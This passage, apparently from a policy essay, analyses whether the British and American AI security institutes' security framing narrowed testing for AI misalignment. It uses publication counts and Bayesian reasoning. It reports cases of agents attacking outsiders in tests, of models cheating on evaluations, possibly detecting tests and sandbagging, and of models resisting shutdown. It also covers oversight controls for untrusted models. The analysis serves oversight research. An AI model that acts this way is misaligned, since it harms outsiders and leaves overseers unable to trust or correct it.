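The American instruction to focus on "demonstrable" risks favours dangers that testers already know how to measure. They can demonstrate a hacking risk by running an attack and recording whether it works. A test for misalignment may end as the British sabotage studies did, with no confirmed case and some doubt about whether the model had detected that it was being tested. A manager following the instruction would find spending on the hacking test easier to justify. The instruction is also partly circular, because a risk often becomes demonstrable only after somebody has funded a test for it.

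This obstacle should shrink as evidence accumulates. In summer 2026, agents attacked outsiders during tests, which demonstrated the risk fairly conclusively, and by October the center and its partners had issued guidance on such events. They have not published a test, but they have had only a few months to build one and get permission to release it.

Partner agencies could have a more lasting effect. In a March 2026 presentation to an advisory committee, NIST (2026) described the center as the hub for AI testing across the government. Its national security tests covered cyber, chemical and biological dangers. One goal of the TRAINS taskforce, which the center chairs, was to pass findings to national security officials "for use in their mission space". An agency that defends computer networks will want to know about hacking and a health agency will want to know about pathogens, but no member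 of the taskforce has dealing with AI systems that disobey their operators as its main purpose.

Security agencies can take up that concern, though. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, named autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" as a potential future threat. According to the House of Lords Library, he said the public would expect MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking about it already. The institute had announced five months earlier that it would study such behaviour, so MI5 may have got the idea from it. Either way, a partner agency publicly endorsed the subject a month before the institute published its first test for misalignment.

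Security work can also lead people to assume that danger comes from an outside enemy. In his letter defending the center's freedom to publish, Budd warned of adversaries stealing American technology and of foreign states planting malicious instructions or poisoning data, but he didn't mention models that cause trouble on their own. The five focus areas that NIST listed for the center in March reflect the same assumption: adoption of AI at home, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. A misaligned American model fits only under secure deployment. NIST put the center's study of cheating roughly there, on a slide about securing AI agents, so misalignment did have a small place in the programme.

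Secrecy is different because it can hide tests without stopping them. The center's agreements provide for sharing results confidentially with developers. Gizmodo described the June 2026 halt in publication as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews powerful models and how much the public sees. Over time, secrecy could also weaken the testing itself, because methods for detecting sandbagging or deception are still immature, and testers who can't publish them lose the chance for outsiders to find mistakes.

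### How it could protect them

A security label can protect work on loss of control from political criticism. In February 2026 a member of the British parliament asked how the government defined loss of control, in a question filed under national security. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, did not have to explain why a security institute was working on the subject. He replied that models could behave in unintended ways, that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously, and that the institute was researching it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

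On 29 November the institute went further in a letter to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, who read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also wrote that current safety techniques were significantly limited and that it had found no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham responded by proposing four international principles. The first was that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to step in when it goes wrong.

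The concern about misuse may have helped the concern about AI improving AI get attention. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the exchange begins with criminals and adversaries using AI, then turns to companies using AI to improve AI. Burnham's answer covered both, and he said that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. As a prime minister worried about hackers, he was already listening to the institute. But he also credited Rishi Sunak with founding it, which Sunak did under its old name, so the institute's influence may have come from its work rather than from the word "security".

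The other form of protection is to treat a model as an untrusted insider, an idea already familiar to security staff. A bank can require a second signature on large payments without knowing whether a clerk is honest. The same approach to AI agents is easier to justify to officials who find talk of machine motives far-fetched.

That advantage is also a limitation, because the insider model encourages work on oversight more than propensity tests. A bank with good controls, for example, seldom measures how many of its clerks would steal if they had the chance. The American record largely fits this pattern, with two publications on oversight since the renaming and none under misalignment. The British record has eight of each, so the insider model can't fully explain it.

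### Securitisation

In political science, securitisation theory describes what happens when someone calls a problem a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They treated calling something a security issue as an act, like making a bet or a promise, in which "by saying the words, something is done" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*). Buzan and Wæver later defined securitisation as treating something as an existential threat to something valued, so as to allow a call for "urgent and exceptional measures" (quoted in Stritzel 2007). *Does Security exist outside of the speech act?*, also from E-International Relations, stresses that the attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it.

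By that definition, the British renaming of February 2025 hardly counts as securitisation. Fraud doesn't threaten a nation's existence, and the government didn't seek exceptional powers alongside the new name. The American decisions of 2026 fit better, since they included classified tests of hacking ability and a request that companies withhold new models from an ally. Burnham's appeal in November also fits, because it presented the loss of human control as an urgent danger requiring international action.

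The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect security language to push out misalignment. The outcome depends on which threats the audience accepts. In Washington those were mostly hackers and China, while in London they came to include AI systems themselves. But the theory doesn't explain why the two governments settled on different threats, as a causal account would have to.

### How much does money explain?

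The UK institute published eight posts under misalignment after it was renamed. If the number of such posts were proportional to budget, a center with an eighth of the money would have published about one, so publishing none would need little explanation.

The size of the American budget is uncertain. The Associated Press reported $10 million a year, but the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put the center's operating budget at $15 million. It estimated that the center would need at least $84 million a year for its AI-readiness tasks under the AI Action Plan, slightly more than the whole British budget implied by the Associated Press comparison. On this estimate, the center couldn't afford even the work the White House had assigned to it.

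But money doesn't explain how the center chose among projects. The center issued 17 publications, while an eighth of the UK institute's 73 posts would be about nine. Six of the 17 evaluated Chinese models. The center also had the records and the search tool from its cheating study, so a follow-up on how often American models break their instructions would probably have been fairly cheap.

The security framing may have had more effect where money was short. A well-funded institute can pay for all the work listed in its mandate and still have money for other subjects, while a poorly funded one has to choose, and its managers can most easily defend the listed projects. In that case, even identical mandates would have affected the institute in Washington more than the one in London.

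Britain's latest funding promise came too late to affect the comparison. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) refers to another £500 million in the November budget, but that money also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

### Directors came and went

In April 2026 the US center's director lost the job within days of being hired, ABC News reported. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, took over that month and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, then also became the center's acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Brennan Center wrote that CISA, a partner that shares responsibility for the center's classified tests, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

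The center's leadership turnover began ten months after the June 2025 renaming, so it can't explain why the center hadn't already published a test showing that a leading American model deceives its operators. The turnover could discourage such a test later, because the project would be new and awkward, and an institute without a settled leader is likely to avoid projects like that.

The UK institute changed leaders too. Beaumont was its director at the end of 2025, and Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026. That month the government made Jade Leung vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute had also just moved to a different department. It still published its two most detailed studies of unsanctioned attacks in September and October. Researchers who had worked on misalignment for at least a year produced those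 studies, so retaining technical staff may matter more than retaining leaders.

### What the White House wanted

The Trump administration's priorities are an alternative explanation that is harder to separate from framing, because they could have produced both the wording of the center's mandate and its choice of tests. An administration that mainly wants to beat China will write about adversaries in a mandate and ask for evaluations of Chinese models. In its March presentation, NIST ties nearly all of the center's testing to items in the AI Action Plan. Even if Lutnick had kept the center's old name and duties, the staff would still have received the plan's instructions.

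Framing has an independent effect only if it keeps influencing the work after the people in charge want something else. Spring 2026 offers a partial test. In May, when the center signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Axios described a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. The headline, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), used the old word, "safety", although the article said officials wanted to understand the models' security implications.

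The center's written duties stayed the same through this change. If those duties had been limiting work on misalignment, that work should have stayed rare, but if the main obstacle had been a lack of political interest, it should have increased. The center helped write the October guidance on agents' uninstructed actions, which supports the political explanation. However, it published no test of such actions, which is hard to interpret because of the June halt in publication.

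### Access to models

British testers depend on the goodwill of American companies for access to new models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until American agencies had tested them. An unnamed official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appears to have complied, which probably explains its decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 better than the July incident does.

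The administration dropped the request after 17 days. The Telegraph first reported the reversal, and the Straits Times covered it in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). While the request lasted, it threatened British tests for misuse and misalignment equally. It still shows that security framing can limit who tests a model, largely regardless of what they test for, because officials who regard a model as a national asset treat even an ally's testers as outsiders.

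The US center was in a stronger position to test models. By March 2026 its agreements gave it "privileged access" to models before and after release, and companies waived their terms of service so its staff could try to break the safeguards. Poor access therefore can't easily explain why it published less on misalignment than the UK institute. The agreements may restrict what the center can release, but the UK institute also relied on companies' cooperation and still published unflattering results about OpenAI and Anthropic.

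### Models that could finally misbehave

Tests for misalignment became more informative as models improved. Seven of the British institute's eight posts categorized under misalignment date from 2026, when models had become capable enough to do noticeable damage.

This explains much of the growth in Britain, so that growth can't automatically be credited to the new name. It doesn't explain the gap between the countries, since both institutes were looking at largely the same American models. The British institute was better prepared for the change because it had been planning and hiring for work on loss of control before the renaming. That head start is a serious alternative to any explanation based on events from 2025 onward.

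### Institutes that kept "safety"

Japan, South Korea and Australia all have institutes with "safety" in their names. If the name made much difference, these institutes should do more work on misalignment, relative to their size, than one with a security mandate.

Japan AISI's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), a guide for organisations whose AI systems go wrong, gives this idea little support. It recommends judging a system by its observability, meaning how well staff can see what the system is doing and why, and its controllability, meaning how well they can contain a problem without shutting everything down. The worst case is a system that staff can neither observe nor control. In one of the guide's scenarios, an AI agent malfunctions while planning.

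The guide is about loss of control in a practical sense, but it emphasises commercial harms, such as bad management decisions, losses from automated transactions and damage to a brand. It also borrows its structure from NIST's advice on cybersecurity incidents. A safety institute in Tokyo thus started from a security framework, much as the American agencies did nine months later. The American guidance deals more directly with agents that break their operators' rules, so of these two documents, the one from the institute with "safety" in its name covers misalignment less.

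The European Union's AI Office has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name, and its code of practice for developers lists loss of control as a risk. This suggests that the office expects companies to examine that risk, but it doesn't show whether the office tests for it.

A fair comparison would sort everything these bodies have published, including the South Korean and Australian work, by the rule used for Britain and the United States, and would allow for differences in budget. One Japanese guide and one European code are too little evidence for that comparison. They show only that governments can address loss of control whether the body responsible has "safety" in its name, "security" or neither.

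The institutes' international network has also dropped "safety" from its name, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) pointed out. Its founding *Mission Statement* (2024) committed members to cooperate on "AI safety research, testing, and guidance". In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

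The new name doesn't mention security either. It describes a method, which members could use to study misuse, misalignment or anything else. Perhaps they wanted a name that governments with very different views of AI could accept, although the official explanation doesn't say so. The change weakens the assumption that a body that drops "safety" from its name must be turning to security. It also suggests that "safety" had become less useful to governments generally. If so, the British and American renamings may partly reflect the same political shift.

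### How far can so few cases go?

Even the gap in the counts is less solid than it looks. Of the UK institute's 73 posts since its renaming, eight, or 11 per cent, fall under misalignment. Suppose that each of the US center's 17 publications had the same chance of doing so:

P(none in 17) = (65/73)¹⁷ ≈ 0.14

The center would then have had about a one in seven chance of publishing nothing on misalignment. With the stricter British count of five studies, the chance is about 30 per cent. Publications are not fully independent, since a team that builds one test often gets several papers out of it, but that clustering makes a count of zero even more likely. The American count of zero is therefore compatible with the center having the same interest in misalignment as the British institute but working on a much smaller scale.

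Evidence from inside each institute is more useful than the comparison between them. After its name changed, the British institute continued the programme on loss of control it had already planned, and later published propensity tests. This is good evidence that the security framing did not stop the work in Britain, though it can't show whether the work would have grown faster without that framing.

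The American evidence is weaker. The changes to the consortium's terms and the center's duties would have made tests for misalignment harder to justify, but no public evidence shows that the center dropped a planned test because of the new wording. A list of its projects from before and after June 2025, or a former employee's account, could provide that evidence. The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press in November described whom the center's staff report to but not what they test.

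## What does each reading predict, and how have the predictions fared?

The two readings predict different publications from the institutes since 2025. If security framing narrowed evaluation, published tests of danger should cover only hacking, chemistry and biology, and evaluations of foreign models should make up a growing share of the output. There should be no propensity tests. When a model does something nobody authorised, the institute should treat it purely as a security breach and investigate how the model got out, but not what caused the attempt.

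If work on misalignment continued, we would expect an institute to publish propensity tests regularly, say at least one every six months once it has had time to build them. We would expect its evaluations of new models to report what the models do uninstructed as well as what they can do. We would also expect it to fund alignment research and analyse incidents as alignment failures.

### The scores so far

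| Reading | Prediction | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Tests stay within cyber, chemical and biological risk | Failed | Mostly held in public |
| Narrowing | Share of foreign-model evaluations grows | Barely held (0 of 25 to 2 of 73) | Held (0 of 7 to 6 of 17) |
| Narrowing | No propensity tests | Failed | Held in public, except on censorship |
| Narrowing | Unsanctioned behaviour treated purely as a security breach | Failed | Failed, on the evidence of guidance |
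| Continuity | Regular propensity tests | Held | Failed in public |
| Continuity | Alignment findings in evaluations of new models | Partly held | Failed in public |
| Continuity | Funded alignment research | Held | No public evidence |
| Continuity | Incidents analysed as failures of alignment | Held | Partly held, in guidance only |

"In public" marks the scores that unpublished testing could reverse.

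The results for Britain are mostly clear. UK AISI's blog index lists five studies of uninvited behaviour between November 2025 and September 2026, with no gap longer than five months. The result for new models is only partial because the institute tested Kimi K3 only for hacking.

The American scores on incidents are harder to settle, because the center has published advice about incidents but has not analyzed a particular one. In that advice, NIST, NSA and CISA distinguished control incidents from cybersecurity incidents and defined a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't. Agencies that saw only security breaches would not have needed these categories. The NSA (2026) announced that its Super Intelligence Security Center had joined the work, so the distinction also has the support of an agency that spends much of its time on foreign adversaries.

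Most of the remedies are still ordinary security measures, such as limiting network access to an approved list, but one is for companies to give agents instructions that clearly state the limits of a task. In the UK institute's September simulation, a single sentence stating such limits had sharply reduced the worst behaviour. The last American score is "partly held" because the advice covers ways to contain misaligned behaviour and one of its causes, but doesn't address why a model would overstep a limit that nobody had stated.

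Adding up the rows would be misleading. "No propensity tests" and "regular propensity tests" cover nearly the same observation, as do the two rows on incidents. The row on foreign models has little bearing on misalignment, because a government worried about China would order those evaluations whether or not it cared about misaligned models.

Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who writes down these predictions in December 2026 knows most of the results and can choose a definition of "regular" that fits them. This objection applies less to the British record. The institute announced in May 2025 that it would test models' propensities, six months before it published such a test, and it could have failed to deliver. The nearest American equivalent is Microsoft's statement in May 2026 that it would work with the center on "unexpected behaviors", but that work has not yet produced a public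 result.

### How much should one investigation change a reader's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, giving each reading of the UK institute a 50 per cent chance. The reader thinks an institute that had narrowed its work would publish an alignment investigation with probability 0.2, and one that had continued it with probability 0.8. Then the institute publishes one, as it did in October 2026:

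P(continuity | investigation) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

In a hypothetical group of 100 institutes, 50 narrowed their work to misuse and 50 continued working on misalignment. Ten of those that narrowed published an investigation, as did 40 of those that continued. If all we know about an institute is that it published one, the chance that it continued working on misalignment is 40 in 50, or 80%.

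How much the investigation raises the probability of continuity depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, here four to one. A sceptic might say that any institute would investigate an incident this embarrassing, and raise the first probability from 0.2 to 0.6. The investigation would then raise the probability of continuity only from 50 to 57 per cent.

Later studies shouldn't all be given full weight either. A second piece of evidence with the same four-to-one ratio would raise the reader's confidence in continuity from 80 to 94 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. The British studies are not independent, since some of the same people worked on the sabotage tests and the incident. Once an institute is known to have such a team, another study is fairly likely on either reading. If the second study had a probability of 0.6 under narrowing and 0.9 under continuity,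 that confidence would rise from 80 to only about 86 per cent.

### Why silence says less in Washington

The main evidence about the US center is that it has published no propensity test of an American model. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the center would have published such a test if it had run one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the center has run such a test with probability 0.8 if its work on misalignment continued, and 0.2 if the work narrowed. Let p be the chance that it publishes a test it has run. The public sees nothing if there was no test, or if officials held the results back. The probability of silence is therefore 1 − 0.8p under continuity and 1 − 0.2p under narrowing. Starting from even odds:

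P(continuity | silence) = (1 − 0.8p) / (2 − p)

| Chance of publishing a completed test (p) | Silence under continuity | Silence under narrowing | Continuity after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 10% | 92% | 98% | 48% |

The center's silence would be strong evidence that its work had narrowed if it published every evaluation, but very weak evidence if it published only one in ten. The share it publishes for American models is unknown, but by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and published at most six, or about 15 per cent. At that rate, silence would lower the chance that the work had not narrowed only from 50 to 48 per cent.

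The center's secrecy would not weaken a published test as evidence. The test's probability would be 0.8p under continuity and 0.2p under narrowing, so p cancels out and the ratio is four to one in favor of continuity. One published American propensity test would therefore be much stronger evidence than another year without one.

The center's six published reports on Chinese models include no tests for uninvited behaviour. This is better evidence for narrowing than the absence of any full report on an American model, because officials have let the center publish its reports on Chinese models. Suppose the center would publish nine in ten of the tests for uninvited behaviour that it ran on Chinese models. Suppose also that it would have run one with probability 0.5 under continuity, allowing for the chance that it saved such tests for the more capable American models, and 0.2 under narrowing.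 Finding no such tests in the reports then lowers the probability of continuity from 50 to 40 per cent, which is still a modest change.

### Four tests for 2027

The table sets a deadline of 31 December 2027. The last column is a judgement from the record so far.

| Question | Expected if evaluation narrowed | Expected if misalignment work continued | Likelier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the final uplift guidance cover models acting on their own? | No | Possibly | No |
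| Will the US center publish a propensity test of an American model? | No | Yes, if officials allow it | No |
| Will a joint UK-US evaluation go beyond cyber? | At most to chemistry or biology | To uninvited behaviour | Uncertain |
| Will the next UK trends report include measures of misalignment? | No | Yes | Yes |

**Uplift guidance.** NIST is taking comments on its draft until 22 February 2027. Uplift is about how much a model helps a person, so a final version that ignored models acting on their own would be unsurprising on either reading and show very little. If NIST added advice on models that carry out a whole attack for a user unaided, that would still be about misuse. Advice on models that go beyond the user's request, or deliberately give poor help, would be about misalignment. Including it would be modest evidence for continuity, particularly in a document about misuse, which would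 not need to cover it.

The final version may also miss the deadline. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency asked for comments on an earlier draft by 31 March 2026. Eight months later, NIST's news list for the center showed no final version. At that pace the uplift guidance would appear in late October 2027 at the earliest. (The list omits the benchmark draft as well, so the center has issued at least 18 publications since June 2025, not 17. The extra one belongs under "other" and changes none of the scores.)

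**An American propensity test** would be the strongest evidence yet for continuity in the United States. For it to count, the center would have to name an American model, give it a chance to misbehave without telling it to, and publish how often it did. Another study of how cheating distorts scores would not be enough. The test would also show that neither the word "demonstrable" in the mandate nor the center's small budget had ruled such work out.

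If no test appears and the center goes another year without publishing a full report on an American model, the question would remain about as open as it is now. But if the center resumed those reports and they covered only hacking, chemistry and biology, secrecy would be a much weaker explanation for the missing test, and the narrowing reading would gain a good deal of support.

The center could learn about misbehaviour with less effort by using companies' own reports. The October practices ask companies to notify the government of control incidents and to share information about them publicly, as Townsend also reported. If companies do so, the center could publish totals without testing anything. These totals would help oversight, but they would count only the incidents that companies noticed and chose to report, so they couldn't replace a propensity test.

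The two institutes jointly tested o1 in 2024 for biology and software skills as well as hacking, and Kimi K3 in 2026 for hacking alone. Adding biology to the next joint test would restore some of the earlier breadth and show that the two governments could again cooperate on more than one subject, but it would show nothing about misalignment.

The result would be more revealing if both institutes signed a test of what a model does without being asked. The UK institute already publishes such tests, so the new information would be that the US institute had agreed to one. There may be no joint evaluation in 2027, but that could easily have a political cause, since in September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the UK institute. A larger international exercise wouldn't settle the matter either. One that UK AISI reported in July 2025 covered leaks of sensitive information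 and fraud as well as hacking, which is broader than cyber but still mostly about misuse.

The UK institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. If the report is annual, the second could appear within weeks and settle this question before 2027. The first already had a chapter on loss of control, so another like it shouldn't be enough. The second should give at least one rate of uninvited misbehaviour, for models from more than one developer, measured in a way that later editions could repeat.

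The institute already has the material to meet the standard, including its cheating rates for five models from two companies, so meeting it would add only a little to an already good British record. Failure would be more surprising, and would suggest that the specialists' findings on misalignment had not become part of the institute's regular account of AI risk. Failure could also have a technical cause, since a trend line means little if each new model is better than the last at recognising when it is being tested.

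### Other documents on the way

Comments on NIST's draft classification of attacks on AI agents close on 18 December 2026. NIST says the document covers attacks and ways to mitigate them, so the final version will be about adversaries whichever reading is right, and that focus would not be evidence of narrowing.

NIST's planned revision of its general guide to cybersecurity incidents is a better test, but it has no announced date. NIST listed the revision as future work after its May workshop, along with new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. The revised guide might keep the October practices' separate category for uninstructed actions, which thousands of ordinary security teams could then use. If it instead classifies such actions as cybersecurity incidents, the narrowing reading's fourth prediction, which has so far failed in the United States, would begin to come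 true.

### What Congress could change

The center's duties come from the Commerce Secretary, so a later secretary could rewrite them with another announcement. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

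Such a law would make the center harder to abolish, but its effect on misalignment evaluation would depend on the duties it listed. If Congress copied the present wording about "demonstrable risks", the narrow examples would become harder to change. If the law named loss of control, managers could cite it when asking for staff to study that risk.

Congress has been slow to pass AI legislation. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One pending bill would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. Mandatory reports could give the government a fuller record of uninstructed behaviour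 than voluntary notices would.

Some proposals would attach consequences to test results. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Someone would then have to define "unsafe". If the definition covered what a criminal could do with a model, more capability tests would be needed. If it also covered models likely to defy their operators, propensity tests would be required. Those tests would have to meet a much higher standard than today's, because a company would probably challenge in court any decision based on a few simulated runs.

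In the same week, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). Government testing therefore has support in both parties, but its scope would depend on what it tests for.

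An earlier bipartisan draft drew much the same criticism. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that their plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress overrode state laws, more would depend on what federal testers chose to examine.

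Of the proposals, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, deals most directly with misalignment, but it would give the job to a new cabinet-level agency rather than the center. The agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of some of them, such as "subverting shutdown commands." The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the agency was running and ban superintelligence altogether, so it faces many more obstacles than a bill that only funds the center. Even this bill's summary describes resistance to shutdown as a capability. An agency that followed the summary literally could test whether a model is able to defeat a shutdown command without testing whether it tends to.

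The White House can also move the center's work without waiting for Congress. In October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the vice president and the Treasury Secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is meant to carry out an accord with six leading developers, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). That body could take over part of the center's work on standards. A force run by the head of the intelligence services might also keep more test results secret, so a lack of published results in 2027 would be even less informative than it is now.

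Any of these changes would affect how to score the American predictions. If Congress ordered the center to test for loss of control and the center then published a propensity test, the test would be evidence that the law worked. Only a test that the center publishes while the 2025 mandate is still in force could show that such work can survive under it.
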